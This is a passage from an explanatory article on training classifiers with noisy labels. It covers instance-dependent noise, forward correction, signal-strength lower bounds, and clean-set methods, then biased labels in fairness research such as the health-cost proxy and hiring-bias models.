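Now suppose the 20 mislabeled wolves are the ones photographed in snow, because the annotator mistakes every wolf in snow for a husky. The model gets one more weight, for snow, and all 20 wrong labels change it in the same direction. With the same step size, the model reproduces the wrong labels after 28 steps instead of 470, so stopping after 50 steps is too late. Once training is complete, a new wolf in snow gets a score of −0.91.

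Held-out labels from the same annotator would not reveal the mistake, because the model's agreement with them rises from 80% to 100% as it learns to label wolves in snow as huskies. Validation on those labels would therefore favor further training. Small-loss selection soon treats the wrong labels as reliable. If a different annotator had labeled one of these wolves correctly, that photograph would have the highest loss and selection would discard it. Early-learning regularization would likewise keep the model predicting "husky" for wolves in snow, as it did early in training.

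Han and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only random flips. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) tested errors that depend on the item. They degraded images, for example by reducing the contrast until a dog looked like a black cat, and had a group of classifiers label the results. Co-Teaching and DivideMix sometimes failed on these labels in ways they did not when fallible raters produced a similar amount of noise. How often a method fails therefore depends on the structure of the errors as well as their number.

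### Forward correction with the exact matrix

Forward correction multiplies a network's predictions by the transition matrix T before comparing them with the given labels. It does not rely on the order of learning, and in principle it can recover the target even where the wrong label is the most common one. Researchers usually blame its disappointing results in practice on errors in the estimated matrix. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by supplying the exact matrix.

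They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 passes through the data, instead of their usual 120. At first the corrected network was more accurate than an uncorrected one, especially on CIFAR-100. Then its accuracy fell until the correction made no difference. The study as a whole covers uniform flips at rates from 20% to 90%, 40% flips between similar classes such as cats and dogs, and item-dependent noise with a separate matrix for each of 50 groups of images.

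The next table compares methods by percentage accuracy, using results from the same study. The third method starts from a pretrained network and combines forward correction with training on blends of two images.

| Data and noise | No correction | Forward correction | Correction with pretraining and blending | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 86.8 | 86.8 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
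| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 79.4 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 62.9 | 63.3 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% uniform | 42.7 | 42.9 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 85.0 | 87.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 62.0 | 61.5 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 46.7 | 46.6 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% uniform | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50.1 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% uniform | 10.1 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 31.5 |

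Forward correction helps noticeably only when the errors fall between similar classes. The paper does not specify whether the correction in this comparison used the exact matrix, so the table is weaker evidence than the long training runs. Feng and colleagues describe their improved versions of the correction as fully competitive with selection methods. The improved version in the table does worse than DivideMix in every row, by 15 points at 80% noise on CIFAR-10. However, a variant that trains only a simple classifier on the pretrained features does better than DivideMix at 90% noise.

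### The single-label argument

To explain the fall, Feng and colleagues imagine a training set that contains every possible item exactly once, with one noisy label each, and a network flexible enough to choose its prediction for each item separately. If an item's label is j, the corrected loss is

−ln(T₁ⱼp₁ + … + T_Kⱼp_K).

The sum in parentheses is a weighted average of the entries in column j of the matrix. It is largest when the network puts all its probability on the class with the largest entry, so the lowest loss always comes from a fully confident prediction.

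The transition-matrix correction needs disagreement among labels to work. The doubtful photograph from the section on transition matrices shows a husky with probability 0.1, a wolf with probability 0.3 and a coyote with probability 0.6. Suppose it has one label, "wolf", which is given to 80% of true wolves, 50% of true coyotes and no true huskies. Predicting the true probabilities gives a loss of −ln 0.54, or 0.62, while predicting a wolf with certainty gives a lower loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the same photograph had 100 labels, about 30 would be "coyote", and the certain prediction would have an infinite loss because true wolves never receive that label.

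The correction helps at first because each training step moves the prediction toward the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the current prediction and the label. For this photograph, they are 44% for a wolf and 56% for a coyote, so "coyote" is still ahead. Without the correction, the step would push toward 100% "wolf". Even with the correction, though, training counts the same label as new evidence on every pass. If each pass moved the prediction all the way to the new probabilities, "wolf" would be ahead after two passes and would reach 98% after ten.

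Under uniform noise, the largest entry in each column is the one for the labeled class. The corrected network therefore ends up reproducing its labels, as an uncorrected one does, and with a flip rate of ρ both are right on at most about a fraction 1 − ρ of the items. Under other kinds of noise, the two networks can make different predictions. With one example matrix from Feng and colleagues, the corrected network predicts "bird" whenever the label is "dog" and "dog" whenever the label is "cat". If the three classes are equally common, it is right 43% of the time, compared with 41% for a network that reproduces its labels. Feng and colleagues suggest that even in such cases training often gets stuck near the given label, because the gradients almost vanish once a prediction is nearly certain.

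The argument does not contradict the proof that forward correction is consistent, because that proof concerns the lowest expected loss over the whole population. But the argument describes only items the network has memorized, and test images are new. If it applied to them, flipping half the labels would imply an accuracy of at most 50%, yet the table lists almost 80% on CIFAR-10. Either those networks had not finished memorizing, or they still applied the shared pattern to images they had not seen. The argument also assumes that nothing prevents the network from treating each item separately, so it does not cover early stopping, strong weight penalties or restricted models.

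The fall in accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the conjecture that large, deep networks do not benefit from early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used only two classes, and at most about 40% of their labels were wrong, but neither study shows which difference matters.

Feng and colleagues tested how much it matters that each image has only one label by giving each CIFAR-10 image up to ten noisy labels. As the number of labels per image increased, the accuracy of a network trained with forward correction rose steadily toward that of a network trained only on the correctly labeled examples.

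## From 2018: the limit set by errors that depend on the item

If an annotator mislabels wolves only when they stand in snow, no single transition matrix can describe the errors. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) asked what guarantees are still possible for a learner when the flip rate ρ(x) varies between items in an unknown way. They published a journal version in 2018.

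Their main guarantee assumes that, at each item, both classes have the same flip rate and that this rate is below 1/2. The two posteriors then satisfy

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x))·(η(x) − 1/2).

The factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so the most common noisy label for every item is also its most likely true class. Massart noise has the same property when each item has one definite true label, but here the items may be ambiguous. If no flip rate exceeds ρ_max, a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess error on noisy labels. With ρ_max = 40%, a classifier within 1 percentage point of the best possible on noisy labels is within 5 points of the best possible on true ones. Any method that is consistent for the noisy labels is therefore consistent for the true ones.

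The guarantee holds only for a cutoff of 1/2. For another cutoff t, η(x) exceeds t exactly when η̃(x) exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). If a clinic wants to flag every patient with more than a 10% chance of a disease, the right cutoff on the noisy posterior is 18% for patients whose labels flip 10% of the time and 34% for those whose labels flip 30% of the time. A clinic that doesn't know the flip rates cannot set these cutoffs. Under class-conditional noise, a learner can minimize the balanced error without knowing the rates, but this is no longer true when the rates depend on the item.

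Label errors preserve the ranking of items if they become more frequent as items become more ambiguous, which is plausible for human annotators. Menon and colleagues showed that, under this condition, an efficient algorithm called Isotron can learn the ranking, provided the true probability rises with some weighted sum of the attributes. They tested it on handwritten 6s and 7s with 44.6% of the labels flipped, more often near the boundary. Isotron classified 80.9% of new digits correctly, compared with 68.7% for an ordinary linear fit.

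In 2020, Cannings, Fan and Samworth proved another upper bound on the excess risk under item-dependent noise. According to Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, the three assumed that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. Both results therefore exclude items whose most common label is wrong.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* allows such items, but its guarantee depends only on the amount of noise. If the two flip rates add up to at most s at every item, training on noisy labels instead of clean ones raises the error by at most 3s, apart from sampling error. For the careless rater who mislabels 20% of all claims at random, s is 0.4 and the bound is 120%, although the actual increase is zero. A useful measure has to distinguish this rater from the one who gets 20% of the claims wrong because they don't know medicine.

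### Relative signal strength

Relative signal strength, which Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues define for any number of classes, makes this distinction. Let η_j(x) be the true probability of class j at item x, and η_max(x) the largest of these probabilities. Let η̃_j(x) and η̃_max(x) be the same quantities for the noisy labels. The relative signal strength at x is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

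(η̃_max(x) − η̃_j(x)) / (η_max(x) − η_j(x)).

The numerator is the probability of the most common label minus that of label j, and the denominator is the probability of the most likely true class minus that of class j. If the denominator is zero, the ratio is treated as infinite, so the most likely true class is excluded from the comparison.

For example, the annotators in the section on transition matrices mistake 20% of wolves for huskies and half of all coyotes for wolves.

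| | Husky | Wolf | Coyote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmistakable wolf:** true probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of labels | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.6/1 = 0.6 | infinite | 0.8/1 = 0.8 |
| **Doubtful photograph:** true probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of labels | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 0.38/0.5 = 0.76 | 0/0.3 = 0 | infinite |

The signal strength is 0.6 for the unmistakable wolf and zero for the doubtful photograph, because the most common label for the doubtful photograph is "wolf" but the best answer is "coyote". In general, the signal strength is zero exactly where following the majority label gives a worse answer than the target.

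The signal strength can also exceed 1. If a photograph shows a wolf with probability 0.6 but annotators label it "wolf" 90% of the time, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.8 and the signal strength is 4. Such labels reflect the true probabilities poorly but make the right answer easier to find.

### A floor that more labels cannot lower

Suppose a share β of the items may have a signal strength of κ or less, and all the others have more. Zhu and colleagues proved that for every method trained only on n noisy labels, some problem within these limits leads to an expected excess risk of at least

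β·(K − 1)/K + c/(κ·√n),

where K is the number of classes and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first does not. If the signal may be weak on 20% of items, the first term is 10 percentage points with two classes and 18 with ten.

The proof puts the whole share β on one kind of item, which always gets the label "1". The true class of these items could be any of the K classes, including class 1. The training data look the same in all K cases, so the learner's answer cannot depend on which case is real. Averaged over the cases, that answer is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so in at least one case it is wrong at least that often. Kearns and Li used the same kind of argument for forged examples, with two cases instead of K.

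The second term comes from the other items. For some of them, the labels are split almost evenly between two classes, so a finite sample sometimes points to the wrong one. Such a mistake can add about 1/κ times as much error on true labels as on noisy ones. Halving κ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to keep this term the same.

Training that ignores the noise almost attains this limit. Suppose the class of candidates contains the best classifier for the noisy labels and has Natarajan dimension V, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. Empirical risk minimization on the noisy labels then has an expected excess risk of at most β plus a term proportional to (1/κ)·√(V/n), apart from logarithmic factors. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues separate the weak items from the rest. Mistakes on the weak items add at most β in total to the excess risk. On the other items,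 a mistake adds less than 1/κ times as much to the risk on true labels as to the risk on noisy labels, and the excess risk on noisy labels goes to zero as n grows.

The remaining gap is between β and β(K − 1)/K. With two classes, a learner who knew which items had a weak signal could toss a coin for each of them and be wrong half the time, while a learner who follows the labels can be wrong on all of them. For the rater without medical knowledge, that is the difference between an error rate of 10% and one of 20%. But a learner cannot tell from the noisy labels which items have a weak signal.

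The theorem describes how the error shrinks but is not a practical guide to sample size. With V = 100, ten classes and κ = 1, the constants in the proof require about 120 million labels to bring the second term down to 5%.

"Nearly optimal" here also refers to the worst problem within the limits, for a learner who has no other information. In the earlier example with flip rates of 30% for wolves and 10% for huskies, the majority label was the less likely answer for 12% of photographs, so those photographs have zero signal strength. The theorem's floor for β = 12% is 6 points, because the limits also allow problems in which those photographs all show unmistakable wolves labeled "husky". In the example, ignoring the noise added only 2 points of error, and a learner who knew the flip rates could avoid that. The theorem therefore isn't evidence against corrections whose assumptions hold.

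Items with a weak but positive signal only slow the learner down. Suppose that, for every κ, the share of items with a signal strength of at most κ is no more than β plus a multiple of κ^α. Then β can be the share of items with zero signal, and the rest of the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−α/(2 + 2α)), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1, halving this part of the error takes about 16 times as many labels, whereas four times as many are enough when all positive signals are strong.

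### When wrong labels do no harm

The floor disappears if no item has a signal strength of zero. Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if every item's most common label is also its most likely true class. They asked which transition matrices guarantee this.

When every item has one definite true class, the condition only requires that, at each item, the correct label be more common than any particular wrong one. With ten classes, the correct label could appear 10.1% of the time and each wrong label 9.99% of the time. Almost 90% of the labels would then be wrong, but training that ignores the noise would still reach the target, given enough data.

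A simulation with handwritten digits shows that this ends abruptly. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network after changing a given share of the labels to random wrong digits.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

When 90% of the labels are wrong, all ten labels are equally common and the network can do no better than chance. At 95%, the correct label is the rarest, so the network learns to predict other labels instead.

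Ambiguous items make the condition much stricter. The second immunity theorem shows that noise is harmless for every possible set of true probabilities only if it is symmetric at each item, meaning that all wrong labels are equally likely and the correct label has the same probability whichever class is the true one. The amount of noise may still vary from item to item. Researchers already knew that symmetric noise is sufficient for immunity, and Zhu and colleagues proved that it is also necessary.

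An accurate and apparently fair group of annotators can fail this test. Suppose they label 80% of each species correctly but mistake wolves only for huskies, huskies only for coyotes and coyotes only for wolves. If a photograph has a 52% chance of showing a wolf and a 48% chance of showing a husky, they will label it "wolf" 41.6% of the time and "husky" 48.8% of the time, because they label a fifth of wolves as huskies. Almost any uneven pattern of errors can change the answer, but only for items that are close to a tie.

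### Ignoring the noise on human labels

The guarantee for ignoring label noise requires a hypothesis class of limited capacity, but deep networks trained end to end can memorize wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the training into two steps. A network that has never seen the noisy labels first extracts features from each image. A linear classifier then learns from those features and the noisy labels, without any correction.

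They tested this on CIFAR-N, which provides human labels for the CIFAR images. Three annotators labeled each CIFAR-10 image. One set of labels uses the majority label, another uses the first annotator's label, and the "worst" set uses a wrong label if any annotator gave one. The table compares the linear classifier with two methods from the public leaderboard, DivideMix and the stronger ProMix. DINOv2 is a large image model trained without labels. The smaller network in the third column learned its features from the unlabeled CIFAR images.

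| Labels | Linear, DINOv2 features | Linear, smaller network | ProMix | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority | 98.7 | 91.8 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, first annotator | 98.8 | 91.7 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 95.7 | 87.8 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.2 | 58.0 | 73.8 | 71.1 |

The paper describes its results as the state of the art across noise levels, but ProMix does better on the worst set. With the smaller network's features, the linear classifier does worse than both leaderboard methods in every row. Most of the linear classifier's advantage therefore comes from the quality of the DINOv2 features, and the comparison with the leaderboard is weak evidence on whether ignoring noise is a good idea.

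In two other experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that keeping the noisy labels from changing the features mattered far more than the choice of loss. They first trained linear classifiers on the same DINOv2 features with several noise-tolerant methods, including mean absolute error and early-learning regularization. The best method reached 96.7% on the worst set, only one point above plain training, and none beat plain training on CIFAR-100. In the second experiment, they trained the linear classifier and then fine-tuned the whole network on the noisy labels. With a smaller version of DINOv2, this fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the worst set from 91.1% to 67.4%.

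In the worst set, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. To find out how many images have no signal, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, and used their predictions as estimates of the two posteriors. They conjecture that at most 4% of the images have zero signal strength. If so, at least 90% of the wrong labels could belong to images whose correct label is still the most common one.

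With ten classes, a no-signal share of 4% would put the floor at 3.6 points. The linear classifier's accuracy is 99.25% after training on clean labels and 95.71% after training on the worst set, a similar loss of 3.5 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from comparing the same kind of classifier on the same two sets of labels. A linear classifier could also fail to detect a small group of images that annotators consistently mislabel, and such a group would have no signal.

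The pattern of errors affects accuracy even with excellent features. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features still reached 99.1% accuracy when Zhu and colleagues flipped half the CIFAR-10 labels uniformly, but 74.7% when they made half the labels wrong in a way that depended on the image.

### Medical images with rare classes

The benchmark in *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) suggests that ignoring noise is less safe in medicine. It also used features from pretrained models, which the noisy labels could not change. One of its data sets has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight categories, the largest 54 times the size of the smallest. The next table gives the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each class, in percent for classifiers trained on DINOv2 features.

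| Method | Clean labels | 40% uniform | 40% between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 62.2 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Two-layer network | 68.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Early-learning regularization | 63.4 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Agreement filter | 66.0 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2 | 50.5 | 35.1 |

The linear classifier loses 21 points under uniform flips, although symmetric noise is harmless in theory. Class imbalance probably explains part of this loss. With 40% uniform flips, roughly 700 images from the largest class get the label of the smallest, which keeps only about 150 correct labels of its own. The immunity theorems guarantee a low overall error with unlimited data. A classifier trained on a few hundred examples of a rare disease may still fail to detect it, and the noise may change which classifier has the best balanced accuracy.

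The agreement filter trains on the examples whose given label matches a simpler classifier's prediction. It does better than early-learning regularization when errors fall between similar classes and worse when they are uniform, so the right choice depends on a noise pattern that the user may not know. Co-Teaching, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, failed completely on three rare categories in the last column, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. Co-Teaching's overall accuracy was still 68%, which would have hidden the failure.

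Class imbalance is only part of the explanation. On images of blood cells, where the largest class is only about five times the size of the smallest, a 40% rate of label errors between similar cell types reduced the two-layer network's score from 98.5% to 82.3%. Early-learning regularization kept the score at 96.3%. Li and Wang created all their errors artificially from the class labels, so their benchmark does not test errors that depend on the individual image. But it does show that good features alone don't make it safe to ignore label noise when the classifier trained on them can fit wrong labels.

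### What a small clean set adds

A learner can get below the floor only by ruling out some of the explanations that fit the same labels. Knowing each item's flip rate would do this, but those rates are rarely available. Two common assumptions, that few items are ambiguous and that each class has some unmistakable items, are too weak, because the lower bound in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* holds even when both are true. The paper concludes that the learner needs either clean labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

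Zhu, Zhang and Ren combine the two. They assume that the flip rates at every item satisfy ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1, so that the noisy label always carries some information. They also assume that experts have checked a small set of items, for which the learner sees both the true and the noisy label. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the flip rates from the checked items, and the noisy posterior from the large noisy set.
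2. Compute the correct cutoff for each item, (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2.
3. If an item's noisy posterior is above the cutoff by more than a safety margin, relabel it as class 1. If it is below by more than the margin, relabel it as the other class.
4. For the items in between, either ask an expert or draw a random label from the estimated true probabilities, with a fresh draw in each pass through the data.

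With flip rates of 30% and 10% and a margin of 0.05, a photograph labeled "wolf" 46% of the time gets the new label "wolf", because 0.46 is above 0.40 + 0.05. At 43%, it would go to an expert or get a random label.

The number of checked items the learner needs depends on the noise. Class-conditional noise has only two rates to estimate, and the error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of checked items. In a simulation with 500 checked items and 5,000 noisy ones, the excess risk was 13.8% after training on the checked items alone and 7.5% on the noisy ones alone. The combined method reduced it to 4.3% with random labels near the cutoff, close to the 3.9% reached with 5,000 correct labels.

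When the flip rates vary with the item, the learner has to estimate two whole functions from the checked items, and the guarantee becomes very weak. With ten attributes and moderately smooth functions, halving the guaranteed error can take more than a trillion times as many checked items. The method did much better than the guarantee in simulations. The table shows the excess risk in one simulation with 100 attributes and 5,000 noisy labels.

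| Training labels | 1,000 checked items | 2,000 checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Checked items only | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Noisy labels only | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Combined, random labels near the cutoff | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Combined, 500 further expert labels | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| Combined, expert labels for all items near the cutoff | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 correct labels | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Here most of the reduction in excess risk comes from the clean labels. Training on 2,000 checked items alone gave a lower excess risk than combining 1,000 checked items, 500 further expert labels and all the noisy ones. Unless an expert labels the items near the cutoff, combining the noisy data with either checked set does little better than using the better of the two sources alone.

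Zhu, Zhang and Ren also applied the method to 26,684 chest X-rays. Software had extracted the original labels from medical records, and radiologists later found 12.6% of them wrong. The F1 score in the next table combines the share of pneumonia cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Training labels | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,670 checked | 82.5% | 0.815 | 0.504 |
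| About 18,680 noisy | 81.5% | 0.863 | 0.373 |
| Combined, random labels near the cutoff | 82.9% | 0.860 | 0.565 |
| Combined, expert labels near the cutoff | 83.4% | 0.867 | 0.572 |
| All correct | 83.5% | 0.870 | 0.574 |

A model trained on the noisy labels alone ranks patients almost as well as one trained on correct labels, but its F1 score is poor because F1 depends on the cutoff as well as the ranking. The combined method with random labels leaves the ranking essentially unchanged and raises the F1 score by half, so the clean set seems to help here mainly in choosing the cutoff. These results come from the version that estimates only two flip rates, and the version with item-dependent rates gave comparable results.

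The checked items may come from a different mix than the noisy ones, but they have to cover every kind of item. If radiologists check only sharp X-rays, the learner has no evidence about how often labels are wrong on blurry ones. The method also can't learn from noisy labels that carry no information. A rater who marks every medical claim as false has flip rates that add up to 1 on those claims. The doctor's checks would reveal the problem, but the learner would have to learn about medicine from the checked claims alone.

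## From 2019: labels biased against a group or measuring the wrong thing

A learner can use a small set of checked labels only if somebody can find the true answers, and for many decisions about people, nobody recorded them. From 2019, researchers in algorithmic fairness studied two ways the recorded labels for these decisions go wrong. Labelers may judge one group more harshly, as when a hiring manager underrates qualified applicants from that group. Or the records may contain a proxy label, an outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.

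### Medical costs in place of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The extra care is meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts each patient's medical costs.

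The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and less trust in the health system. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients therefore had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the enrolled group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

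The algorithm did not use race as an input, and more cost data would only have improved its predictions of the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors that differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
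| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three labels look similar by the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

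The new label may still have some of the old bias. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so a count of diagnoses can understate how sick the patient is. Laboratory results provide a partial check, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels, though such a comparison can only include recorded outcomes.

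### Labelers who reject qualified applicants

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, modeled labels biased against a group. Group A's labels are correct. The disadvantaged group B makes up a share r of the population, and each of its truly positive examples is labeled negative with probability ρ, while its truly negative examples keep their labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 200 of them from group B. The target classifier accepts half of each group. Because applications contain limited information, 20% of the people it accepts are unqualified and 20% of those it rejects are qualified. The hiring manager who labeled the applications marked half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

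| | Applicants | Qualified | Labeled "qualified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, target accepts | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Group A, target rejects | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Group B, target accepts | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Group B, target rejects | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Even among the people in group B whom the target accepts, most are now labeled "unqualified". Empirical risk minimization therefore rejects the whole group, including its 100 qualified members, because that rule disagrees with 210 labels while the target disagrees with 230. But the rule makes 260 true errors and the target makes 200, so the excess risk is 6 percentage points. More labels of this kind would not reduce it.

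### Requiring equal true positive rates

A fairness condition called equal opportunity requires a classifier's true positive rate, the share of positives it accepts, to be the same in both groups. The learner can calculate this rate only from the given labels, but in this model that is enough. The target accepts 320 of the 400 people labeled "qualified" in group A and 40 of the 50 in group B, which is 80% in both cases. The flips removed the same fraction of positives on each side of the target's boundary, so the rate in group B did not change.

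The rule that rejects all of group B has rates of 80% and 0%, so the requirement excludes it. A learner could still reject group B by rejecting everyone, but that rule disagrees with 450 labels, and accepting everyone disagrees with 550. Blum and Stangl prove that the target only needs to be compared with these two rules. Any other rule with equal rates can be adjusted to be closer to the target, without changing those rates or fitting the labels worse, until it errs in only one direction and by the same amount in both groups. Its error on the labels then lies on a straight line between the target's error and that of accepting or rejecting everyone.

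If e is the target's own error rate, the target has the lowest error among rules with equal rates when

r·ρ < (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)).

In the example, r·ρ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is below the right-hand side of 0.375. Without the fairness requirement, ρ itself would have to be below 0.375. The requirement ties the two groups together, so recovery depends on the share of all qualified applicants who have a wrong label. The correct labels in group A can therefore outweigh the wrong ones in group B.

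Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the result in terms of cutoffs. Within group B the flips are class-conditional noise, so they only move the correct cutoff, here from 50% to 25%. Imposing the fairness requirement recovers the new cutoff even when ρ is unknown. They also prove that the limit is exact, and extend the theorem to other distributions if the best available classifier is already fair and meets a robustness condition.

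Other fairness requirements can exclude the target, for example if the false positive rates must also be equal. On the given labels, the target accepts 20% of the negatives in group A but 40% in group B, because many people labeled negative in group B are qualified.

Blum and Stangl also discuss a simpler correction that gives the positive labels in group B more weight until they make up the same share as in group A. In the example, each would count three times, and the learner would recover the target. But this can fail if people are missing from the data. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, the target makes no errors, and group B has 400 members. If two thirds of its 300 unqualified members are missing and half of its 100 qualified members are mislabeled, 50 of the remaining 200 labels are positive. This is a quarter, the same share as in group A, so the correction leaves the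 weights unchanged, and half of the qualified members of group B still have negative labels. Requiring equal true positive rates still works if group A is large enough.

### What must be true of the population

The theorem assumes that the target accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, so the two groups must contain equal shares of qualified people. If the target accepted only 20% of group B and still erred 20% of the time, its true positive rate in that group would be 50%, compared with 80% in group A. The fairness requirement would then exclude the target even if every label were correct.

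The manager's errors must also be spread evenly over the qualified members of group B. Suppose that half of group B went to evening college, and that the manager marks all of them as unqualified and labels everyone else correctly. The numbers in the table stay the same. But another rule rejects everyone in group B who went to evening college and otherwise follows the target. This rule accepts 40 of the 50 people labeled "qualified" in group B, so it satisfies the fairness requirement exactly, and it disagrees with only 180 labels. The learner therefore chooses it over the target and rejects all 50 qualified people in group B who went to evening college.

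### Reweighting toward labels assumed to be fair

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal shares of positives in every group. They also assume that labelers try to be accurate but have a fixed amount of bias, so the biased labels are as close to the true ones as that bias allows. If closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.

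The next table compares this with Blum and Stangl's model. Both reduce a probability of 50% to 25%.

| True probability of being qualified | Label probability, half of positives flipped | Label probability, odds divided by three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 97% |

Jiang and Nachum's labelers mostly misjudge borderline applicants, whereas Blum and Stangl's reject an outstanding applicant as often as a doubtful one.

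To correct the bias, the learner trains a classifier and checks whether it satisfies the fairness condition. If the classifier accepts too few people from a group, the learner gives that group's positive labels more weight and its negative labels less, then trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with the items in somewhat different proportions.

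They tested the method on handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy was 88.2% without correction and 96.2% with it, compared with 97.9% for training on the true labels. The test favored the method, because the learner was told that 10% of the digits are really 2s. The correct digit also remained the most common label for every kind of image, so enough data could have made the correction unnecessary.

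On a standard income data set, the method almost eliminated the difference in acceptance rates, while the error on the recorded labels rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. If those labels are biased, this increase does not show whether the error on the true labels rose or fell.

### Experiments with deliberate bias

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They trained ordinary classifiers on the changed labels and tested them on the original ones. The table shows how far the group's true positive rate fell below the other group's. The second column gives the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features (0.5 is chance).

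| Data | Group revealed by features (AUC) | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Even if a classifier isn't given group membership, it can learn a harsher standard for a group that the features reveal. Otherwise, the flipped labels affect both groups. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell, so the small gap between the groups understates the damage.

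Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when 20% of positive labels are flipped, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The average gap was smaller without the group in six of eight settings, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of them. Their stronger finding is that adding more people from a group helps little if that group's labels are biased.

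### Fairness measurements that can reverse

Biased labels also affect the evidence about whether a classifier is fair. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest.

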